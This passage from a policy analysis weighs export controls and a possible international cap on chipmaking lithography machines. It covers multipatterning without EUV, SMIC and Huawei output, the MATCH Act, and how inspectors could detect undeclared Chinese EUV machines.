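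The extra steps still slow production considerably and lower the yield. A chip that spends three months in the fab and goes through 80 lithography steps averages a little over a day per step, so 25 more steps add about four weeks. Each extra step can also introduce defects. If each one ruined half a per cent of the chips, a yield of 80 per cent would fall to 71 per cent.

### What SMIC and Huawei have made without EUV

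The consultancy TechInsights identified a 7-nanometre SMIC process in a Bitcoin-mining chip in 2022 and in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. In December 2025 it found that a newer Huawei phone processor used a denser SMIC process, though one still less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC also makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor on DUV machines, according to the Economist article in Hindustan Times. In that article, David Dai of the broker Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips further with the tools they have.

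The Economist's industry sources put the yield at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates of a yield as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process and a cost 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's. Both yields may be right, because finer processes and larger chips have lower yields. The cost estimate probably refers to the price of a wafer, because if TSMC's yield were 80 per cent and SMIC's 20, each working SMIC chip would cost four times as much even if the wafers cost the same.

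Multipatterning alone probably doesn't explain a yield of 40 per cent either. For 25 extra steps to halve the yield, each would have to ruin 2.7 per cent of the chips. SMIC's shorter experience with such fine processes is presumably part of the cause.

Output is even less certain. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a report that Huawei planned to ship 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, but they say most of the processors came from a stock TSMC made before American sanctions took effect. For 2026 they give a target of 1.6 million dies (single chips before packaging), and the Ascend 910C contains two. They put China's present capacity at only 1 to 2 per cent of the US-led chip industry's. Yet they estimate that the 90 or so immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year.

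Those figures are far apart. Suppose that an immersion scanner averages 150 wafers an hour round the clock, about half its rated speed, and that a 7-nanometre wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, each covering the whole wafer. One scanner then makes 1.3 million exposures a year, enough for about 26,000 wafers. With room for 60 large dies on each wafer and a yield of 20 to 40 per cent, the results are:

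| | Wafers a year | Working dies | Immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's target for 2026 | 67,000 to 133,000 | 1.6 million | 3 to 5 |
| Scanners China bought in 2024 | 2.4 million | 28 to 57 million | 90 |

If this is even roughly right, a shortage of immersion scanners is not holding Huawei back. Most of China's immersion scanners print memory and less advanced chips. SMIC also needs etching and deposition machines for every extra step, and Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory and packaging, which Fedasiuk and Torres also call bottlenecks. A ban on new immersion scanners would therefore do little at first to slow Chinese AI chip production, because SMIC could shift scanner time from other products.

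### How many immersion scanners replace one EUV scanner

The table assumes 3.8 immersion exposures for each EUV pass (a ratio of 34 to 9). One column uses the rated speeds of both machines. The other uses Patel's average of 65 wafers an hour for EUV and the 150 assumed above for immersion.

| | Rated speed | Speed in use |
|---|---|---|
| EUV wafers per hour | 220 | 65 |
| Immersion wafers per hour | 300 | 150 |
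| Immersion scanners per EUV scanner, same yield | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Immersion scanners per EUV scanner, half the yield | 5.5 | 3.3 |

At these ratios, ASML's immersion sales in 2025 could replace 24 to 40 EUV scanners if yields halved, and 47 to 80 if they did not. ASML booked 48 EUV scanners that year. Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, according to one estimate in Hindustan Times. At half the normal yield, 340 machines could replace 62 to 103 EUV scanners. Those are upper limits, which would be reached only if the machines were used solely for the finest layers of 7-nanometre chips.

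The 340 must refer to immersion scanners or a similarly narrow group. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) reported that ASML had about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines in China in total. (ASML told the website that the 600 in the headline was a mistranslation of its target for yearly DUV capacity worldwide.) The Economist says the 340 are more than double the number at the end of 2023. Spending supports such a rise. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese manufacturers bought more than 13 billion dollars' worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. That would buy about 170 to 230 immersion scanners at the 56 to 78 million dollars each implied by the American Enterprise Institute's estimates.

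The replacement ratio is most favourable for 7-nanometre chips. A 3-nanometre process fits about three times as many logic transistors into the same area, and nobody has shown that a fab could run one in volume without EUV. Wafers made entirely by multipatterning are therefore a poor substitute for those used to make the best AI chips.

TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers could gain more by moving only their least demanding EUV layers to immersion scanners. Moving a tenth of all EUV passes would free the capacity of 31 EUV scanners. At the speeds in use, this would take about 52 immersion scanners, or 40 per cent of the number ASML sold in 2025. Yields would suffer much less than in a process with no EUV.

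Chipmakers are currently moving away from multipatterning. Fouquet told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing it with "more cost-effective single-exposure EUV", Tom's Hardware reports. At 83 million euros each, the 1.6 to 2.8 immersion scanners that replace one EUV scanner cost 136 to 230 million euros, no more than the EUV scanner. Multipatterning is more expensive overall because it needs extra etching, deposition and factory space, but a chipmaker that could not buy an EUV scanner because of a cap might accept the extra cost.

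### Licences in force

The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion models since September 2023. A year later it added two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the United States already restricted for some Chinese fabs. The main technical difference between the two groups is overlay, which is critical for multipatterning. Japan has controlled 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, including lithography, since July 2023, according to TrendForce. Japan's controls matter because Nikon, ASML's only established competitor in immersion, is Japanese.

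Exports that require a licence can still be approved, and *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2026) describes immersion exports as only partly restricted. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the staggered rules gave Chinese firms almost two years to stockpile. They estimate that China took 70 per cent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024, mostly from the NXT:1980 series, and say that Chinese fabs then upgraded machines bought for ordinary chips.

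*The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) proposes three remedies. Regulators would judge a scanner by measures of its capability, such as aperture and overlay, instead of by the buyer's declared use. They would refuse exports of advanced lithography machines to China by default, whoever the buyer is. They would also stop ASML from servicing capable machines already in China. The evidence on upgrades counts against the first remedy unless the capability threshold is low enough to cover machines that a fab could improve later.

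### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, and have the United States impose those limits if they did not. The House's *MATCH Act* (2026), as drafted for introduction, covers all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". After objections from allies and companies, sponsors softened the bill in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

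| | Draft for introduction | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Exports of listed equipment to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed Chinese fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt from countrywide limits | Exempt from countrywide limits |
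| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* confirms that the softer version kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion scanners. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the House and Senate versions identical in substance, but Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes the Senate text as keeping the 150-day deadline and the policy of refusing service licences.

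The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Hindustan Times reported on 3 December that Congress would decide within weeks. A spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told Zhang's newspaper that she expected the defence bill to include it.

The Dutch government objects mainly to American control over Dutch exports. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later in Beijing, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said his government was working to stop the bill from passing. Like the Dutch government, ASML's Dassen fears that the limits would speed up China's own toolmakers. IO+ estimates that up to 9 billion dollars of ASML's Chinese sales are at risk, compared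 with the 1 to 1.5 billion in service revenue usually cited. China has adopted decrees that penalise foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could be punished whichever country it obeyed.

An agreed cap would answer the Dutch objection about sovereignty, since the Netherlands would have signed it. China's decrees would not apply to a limit China had accepted. But the commercial objection would get stronger, because a worldwide freeze on immersion scanners would cost ASML about 11 billion euros a year in sales at current prices, on top of its lost EUV sales.

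### What a servicing ban could do

China already has hundreds of immersion scanners, so supporters of the MATCH Act expect its limits on servicing to have the most effect. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says the limits could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk expect the machines to stop working within a year.

ChinaTalk is more doubtful. ASML's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese, and many would stay and work for the fabs at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. An immersion scanner's light source is an excimer laser, which must be replaced when it wears out. The main suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton, and the bill does not make clear whether they could still supply China. Beijing RSLaser might eventually provide a Chinese substitute, and unauthorised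 suppliers already copy many other parts.

If Huawei's 2026 target needs only three to five scanners, a servicing ban could disable most of SMIC's scanners before it limited Ascend production. The ban would hurt makers of ordinary chips sooner, because they need nearly all their machines.

### Three scopes for a cap

No public source gives the number of immersion scanners in the world. If ASML sold 80 to 130 a year over the past 15 years, it sold about 1,200 to 1,950 in total. The NXT:2000i and its successors might account for 300 to 500 of them. The totals in the table also include about 340 EUV scanners but exclude Nikon's machines.

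| | EUV only | EUV and the newest immersion models | EUV and all immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines to register | About 340 | 650 to 850 | 1,500 to 2,300 |
| Makers | ASML | ASML and Nikon | ASML, Nikon and Chinese makers |
| Harm to ordinary chips | Phones, computers and recent memory | Slightly more | Also cars, electronics and older memory |
| Main leak | Multipatterning | Upgraded older models | Scanners moved from ordinary chips |

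Covering Nikon's new immersion scanners as well would take little work. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that ASML has 98.7 per cent of the immersion market, while Fedasiuk and Torres put its share at 90 per cent. If ASML sells 131 immersion scanners a year, its competitors would sell between two and 15. Nikon's older scanners matter too. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC uses Nikon's NSR-S631E in its 7-nanometre production.

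China's own immersion scanners would be few at first, and Tom's Hardware compares the most advanced one to an ASML model from 2008. But an agreement that limited every foreign immersion scanner and ignored Chinese ones would give Chinese toolmakers their home market.

**EUV only** is the easiest scope to negotiate and verify. It would also preserve the offer to give China secure access to older machines. For the first year or two, chipmakers would probably make few leading-edge chips outside the cap, because they need time to redesign their processes for immersion scanners and install the extra etching machines. After that, the immersion scanners ASML sells each year could offset much of the capacity the cap withheld.

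Extending the cap to only the newest immersion models would miss the NXT:1980 series, which makes up most of what China bought in 2024. Fabs could also upgrade the exempt machines. This scope would more than double the parties' work and close only part of the gap.

**Covering all immersion scanners** would be the most effective way to close the leak, but also the most damaging. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in cars and consumer electronics, and according to the Economist article, China could not expand that production without new DUV machines. The wider cap would also hurt the supply of older types of memory during a memory shortage.

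The parties could reduce the damage by registering every immersion scanner but limiting new ones only at fabs that make advanced chips. American rules already set a threshold for advanced chips, at roughly 16 or 14 nanometres for logic and 18 for DRAM. A fab making 28-nanometre chips could keep buying scanners if it accepted inspections.

Inspectors could check a 28-nanometre fab by dividing its immersion exposures by its finished wafers. A 28-nanometre wafer needs perhaps ten immersion exposures, against about 50 for a 7-nanometre wafer made without EUV. If a tenth of the wafers were secretly 7-nanometre, the average would rise from ten to 14, which inspectors should notice. If only 1 per cent were, it would rise to 10.4, which they would probably miss. At a fab with ten scanners, that 1 per cent could still be about 12,600 wafers a year, enough for 300,000 working AI dies at a yield of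 40 per cent. Inspectors would therefore also have to look at the etching and deposition machines, sample finished wafers, and count the high-bandwidth memory going into AI accelerators.

This mixed rule is probably the best option. An EUV cap could begin without it, as long as the parties registered immersion scanners from the start and agreed on how much growth in multipatterning would trigger a limit. If they waited until chipmakers were clearly using immersion scanners to get around the cap, the chipmakers would already have bought the machines.

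## Finding EUV machines built outside the register

A cap on ASML's scanners would be much less effective if a state secretly built its own EUV machines. China is the only state known to be trying. Its first prototype became widely known only in December 2025, most of a year after engineers finished it.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The main account is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said former ASML engineers had completed the machine in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

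The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. The team tried to match the size of ASML's scanner, failed, and made its own many times larger to get more power. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of the sources. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it knew of no such reports. About a hundred recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk.

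The optics are the prototype's weakest part, because the team could not get mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. An optics institute in Changchun fed EUV light into the optical system, which made the prototype usable, but the mirrors still need a lot of work.

China has neither confirmed this account nor clearly denied it. A commentary in Global Times attacked the reliance on unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory existed, as Asia Times points out. According to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV equipment, but he gave no date. In August 2026, James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, still described the prototype as having made no chips, and nobody has publicly shown any since.

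The Indian news channel WION reported in July 2026 that the prototype was entirely Chinese-made and used a different kind of light source from ASML's. 陳 relays the claim in *ASML首遭中國技術挑戰*, but it rests on unnamed sources and contradicts the earlier account of salvaged parts.

### Other Chinese projects

At least three other Chinese groups have worked on EUV light sources. Lin Nan, who left ASML in 2021, has led one at a state optics institute in Shanghai. In a paper published in March 2025, his team reported turning 3.42 per cent of a laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent, and the team thinks 6 per cent is possible in theory. The team used a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide laser ASML uses. One Chinese columnist suggests this was partly because Chinese industry already makes solid-state lasers in quantity. The efficiency is respectable,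 but it does not show that the laser can deliver enough power for months at a time.

At the Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhao Yongpeng's group vaporises tin with a laser and then passes an electric discharge through the vapour to produce EUV light. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports of about 100 watts of output, but also cites analysts who think the method is hard to scale up. Companies use such sources mainly to inspect masks and test resists.

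The third group is Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, which showed a prototype source at a trade fair in the autumn of 2026 without switching it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports the company's claims of more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser, a conversion efficiency above 2 per cent and over 100 hours of continuous running. No outsider has verified these figures. Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured the 15 watts at the plasma, where the light originates, whereas ASML measures power where the light enters the scanner. The arithmetic supports this, because at 2 per cent a 1,000-watt laser yields 20 watts at the plasma, and even a collector mirror that caught all of it would pass on only about 14.

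Langdao's staff said a low-power source was three to five years from volume production, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*. They said that 90 per cent of the components were Chinese and that import restrictions had blocked key parts among the rest. Chinese firms could make those parts, they said, but less reliably.

Nobody has shown a complete scanner in public. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, brought at most a small model to a chip fair in 2026. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, cite a press report that SiCarrier has an EUV project called "Mount Everest", but could not establish how the project relates to the Shenzhen machine. They also describe a Tsinghua University plan to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, which has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

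### From a light source to a production machine

ASML's early machines also had weak sources, which produced about 10 watts in 2007 and 11 in 2012. It took roughly six more years to reach 125 to 150 watts. If Langdao's source really produced 15 watts and improved at the same pace, it would reach that level in about 2032.

But a weak source slows a scanner without making it useless. With its 250-watt source, the NXE:3400C exposes 135 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². By the timings worked out earlier, it would still expose about 70 an hour with 100 watts and about 13 with 15 watts. A state that wanted a few thousand chips for its own use could accept those rates.

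The estimate assumes mirrors as good as ASML's, which may be harder to make than the light source. Hardwareluxx's *China präsentiert EUV-Laser-Prototyp* says that Zeiss's largest mirrors are a metre across and must be smooth to within 20 picometres, about a tenth of the width of a silicon atom. If poorer coatings made each of eleven mirrors reflect 65 per cent of the light instead of 70, only 44 per cent as much would reach the wafer. Errors in a mirror's shape would also blur the image, which a brighter source can't correct.

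The stages then have to place each layer within a nanometre or two of the one below while moving at high speed. Uptime is another obstacle. A production scanner that is available 90 per cent of the time runs about 650 hours a month, whereas a source that needs attention after every 100 hours would stop the line every four days.

Masks and resist need their own supply chains. An EUV mask is a patterned mirror, and a flaw buried in its coating can reappear in every chip it prints. Japanese companies supply most of the blank masks and the machines that inspect them with EUV light. Low and colleagues write that Chinese firms have barely begun work on EUV resists. Even for older DUV resists, the Chinese share of the market is below 1 per cent.

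Finally, a chipmaker has to risk valuable wafers on the new machine, since toolmakers learn its faults only by running it in a fab. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's. A Chinese executive said of domestic DUV machines in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Export controls have weakened that reluctance, because SMIC can no longer get the machines it prefers.

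### When China might succeed

Published forecasts differ by more than ten years, but they do not all cover the same milestone. In September 2026 Frank Rohmund, the head of Zeiss's semiconductor division, called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" for China to develop EUV machines, Kyriasoglou and Engle report in *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*. UBS analysts said at least a decade. Low and colleagues apply a stricter test, large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips or better. One of their methods starts from the 2025 prototype and adds the 12 to 14 years that ASML took for a comparable stage, which gives 2037 to 2039.

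| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, by Reuters' account | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Pre-commercial EUV machines | 2030 |
| UBS | Chinese EUV technology | 2036 or later |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s |
| Rohmund | Chinese EUV machines | About 2041 |

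The early and late dates could all be right. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. A Chinese prototype might print a working chip in 2030 and still be most of a decade from volume production.

China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach worked, so it can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make the light from liquid xenon. It has recruited people who built ASML's EUV machines, and it can study components from the DUV machines it has. The third phase of its national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, with lithography among the targets, and its suppliers can start work without a business case. Low and colleagues add that AI could speed up simulation, software development and experiments, though they call the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty.

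ASML, however, could rely on suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, and on TSMC, Intel and Samsung to test its machines. Chinese suppliers and fabs have less experience. Controls on other chipmaking equipment also make it harder for the fabs to run the advanced processes needed to test an EUV machine. The lack of a single component or material, such as a good resist, could delay the whole project.

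Many of the forecasters have an interest in the answer. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October 2026 that the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "still pretty low", as Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* reports. In November he said China's advanced chips were 10 to 15 years behind because the country lacks EUV, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He had given the same range in 2024, so by his estimate China had not narrowed the gap in two years.

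Chinese laboratories have the opposite incentive. Two South Korean professors interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that publicity about prototypes is meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its controls are futile. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, recalled an earlier Chinese claim about a DUV machine and said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

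Working test chips are plausible around 2030. A small production line could follow in the first half of the 2030s, with volume production more likely in the second half. A ten-year agreement would have to plan for at least the small line.

### What each kind of evidence would show

Inspectors would look for three stages: a prototype that prints test patterns, a pilot line with a few machines making perhaps a few thousand wafers a month, and mass production.

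**Purchases** are the best early evidence. Carl Zeiss SMT makes EUV optics only for ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of it, so the module accounts described earlier would show if a set went missing. The Shenzhen team bought used parts instead. Banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and sellers on a Chinese auction site were offering ASML lithography machines as late as October 2025. An agreement could require owners to report such sales, or to remove sensitive modules before selling. But purchases become weaker evidence as Chinese suppliers improve, because a country with its own mirrors and lasers would leave few foreign purchase records.

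Resist and blank masks are better signs of production, because a machine needs them for as long as it runs. If each wafer pass took 1 millilitre of resist, a machine that averaged 25 wafers an hour would use about 220 litres a year, while a prototype might need a few litres. Inspectors could spot the difference within months if China still imported its resist.

**Recruitment** gives the earliest but vaguest warning. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, six years before the prototype, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan. Two ASML employees said Huawei's recruiters had approached them since at least 2020, and the Changchun institute advertised openly for lithography researchers. These signs showed that a programme existed but not whether it had built anything. Recruits are also hard to trace, because European privacy law limits how far ASML can follow its former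 staff and recruits worked under false names inside the laboratory. If the programme later sought hundreds of maintenance technicians rather than physicists, that would suggest production.

**Patents and papers** show what researchers are trying. Lin's team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. But patent offices usually don't publish an application until about 18 months after filing, and a government can keep military or sensitive work secret altogether. A halt in publishing can also be a clue, so analysts should investigate if Lin and Zhao both stop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

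**Buildings and electricity** would reveal a prototype only by luck. ASML's scanner draws a little over a megawatt, and an ordinary factory could use that much. Satellite images can show a new fab under construction a year or two before it makes chips, but not which scanners go into it. A prototype that used a particle accelerator as its light source would be easier to spot, because it would need a long tunnel or a large ring, which is hard to disguise. China could also install its machines in an existing SMIC fab without any noticeable new construction.

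**Teardowns** of finished chips come last, because a wafer spends about three months in the fab, and packaging, sale and laboratory analysis take several more. Transistor density alone would not show that a chip was made with EUV, since Huawei says that a design method it calls Logic Folding will help it match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The laboratory would also have to examine the shape of the wiring. Spacer multipatterning tends to leave long parallel lines with gaps that alternate slightly in width, whereas EUV can print more varied shapes in one exposure. Experts might still disagree about a chip that used EUV for only a few layers. A chip that goes straight into a government data centre may never reach a laboratory.

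The timings in this table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Prototype | Pilot line | Mass production | When it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optics, lasers and used parts | Fairly likely | Fairly likely | Weaker as local supply grows | One to three years before the first chips |
| Resist and mask blanks | Hard to tell from research | Likely, if imported | Likely, if imported | Within months of the first regular use |
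| Recruitment | Shows a programme | Suggestive | Suggestive | Up to six years before a prototype |
| Patents and papers | Shows research | Unlikely | Unlikely | About 18 months after the work |
| Buildings and power | Unlikely | Unlikely | Shows a fab, not its machines | One to two years before output |
| Teardowns | No | Only if chips are sold | Likely | Six to 18 months after production starts |

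The pilot line is the hardest stage to detect, because by then a state may have stopped publishing and found domestic suppliers but may not yet sell any chips. People who work there are the most likely source of information, as they were in Shenzhen. Earlier, in March 2025, Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in neighbouring Dongguan. That report may have been about the same project or a different one, and outsiders had no way to check it. Inspectors with a right to follow up such reports could have asked to see the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to request a short-notice inspection, but none has ever used it, partly because a failed accusation would be embarrassing.

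### How many hidden machines would matter

Suppose China hides some machines that expose 50 wafers an hour and do useful work half the time. Each averages 25 wafers an hour, or 219,000 EUV passes a year, compared with 571,000 for an ASML scanner at Patel's rate. The table uses the earlier figures of 179 million passes a year for the 314 registered scanners and 2 million passes for a gigawatt of AI chips. Its last column assumes that only half the usual share of chips work.

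| Hidden machines | Passes a year | Compared with the 314 | AI chips at normal yield | At half the yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 million | 0.6% | 0.5 GW | 0.3 GW |
| 20 | 4.4 million | 2.4% | 2.2 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 50 | 11 million | 6.1% | 5.5 GW | 2.7 GW |
| 100 | 22 million | 12% | 11 GW | 5.5 GW |

Under a freeze, the registered fleet would make about 22 gigawatts of AI chips a year. If the parties considered a 10 per cent addition significant, it would take 20 hidden machines at normal yield, or 40 at half that yield, to reach the threshold. Five hidden machines would hardly affect the world total.

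The hidden machines could matter much more to China. A fab can use EUV for only some of its fine layers, and TSMC's later 7-nanometre processes used it for just four or five. Huawei's target of 1.6 million AI dies for 2026 would take about 133,000 wafers at a yield of 20 per cent. Using EUV for five layers of each wafer would take 665,000 passes a year, which about three of the hidden machines could do. If the simpler process doubled the yield, Huawei could make another 1.6 million dies from the same wafers, enough for 800,000 accelerators. The doubling is a guess, but a gain of that size could give rivals reason to worry about a pilot line long before the line changed any global figure.

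Detection would have to come within about two years, so teardowns alone might reveal the machines too late. If China expanded EUV production as fast as it plans to expand immersion scanner production, from five machines in one year to twenty in the next, it would have 25 EUV machines by the end of the second year, just above the lower threshold.

### If China declares its own machines

China might join and declare its EUV machines, perhaps in exchange for the inspected ASML scanners or guaranteed chips discussed earlier. The register could list them like any other scanner, again counting machines by their projection optics, but the evidence for each entry would be much weaker. ASML and a chipmaker in Taiwan report separately and have different interests, whereas China's toolmaker, fab and government would be closely connected. ASML would also have no engineers on site, no data stream and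 no delivery records to compare.

Inspectors would therefore have to do more themselves. They would need to stay permanently at the factory that assembles the machines and at the workshop that coats the mirrors, and count each set of optics as it left. They could fit their own sealed counters and electricity meters in the fab. They would have to recalibrate their estimates from materials, since a discharge source wears out different parts from ASML's source, but resist would still work as a check.

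A rule based on throughput would be hard to apply to prototypes, because engineers rebuild them constantly. The parties could give every prototype a fixed rating, say 100 wafers an hour, and lower it only after a timed test. The owner of a slow machine would then have a reason to invite inspectors. A small exemption for research machines, like New START's for test bombers, would also make sense if it limited the number of wafers.

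China's first declaration would be the most awkward. To prove it complete, China would have to show how many mirrors, lasers and stages it had made, including failed ones, and where they had gone. It would also have to admit which parts came from ASML machines or from suppliers that should not have sold them. A list of those parts could help inspectors find modules missing from ASML's records, but China would be very unlikely to hand it over if prosecutors could use it, so the parties might have to promise not to punish past purchases.

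China and ASML would both fear espionage. The best-qualified inspectors would be former ASML engineers, whom China would suspect of reporting its weaknesses to their old employer. ASML would worry about what their questions might reveal to China. Inspectors from other countries, trained on machines that ASML lent to the international body, would take longer to prepare but would be a safer choice.

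No amount of inspection would give the other parties the leverage over China that they have over ASML's customers, because if China left the agreement, its own engineers would go on servicing the machines it had built. Offering China two ASML scanners a year would reduce its need for home-made ones, since at the rates used here two ASML machines do the work of about five hidden ones. But the offer would probably not end the programme. One of the people who described the Shenzhen project to Reuters said its aim was to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines, with the United States out of the supply chain altogether.
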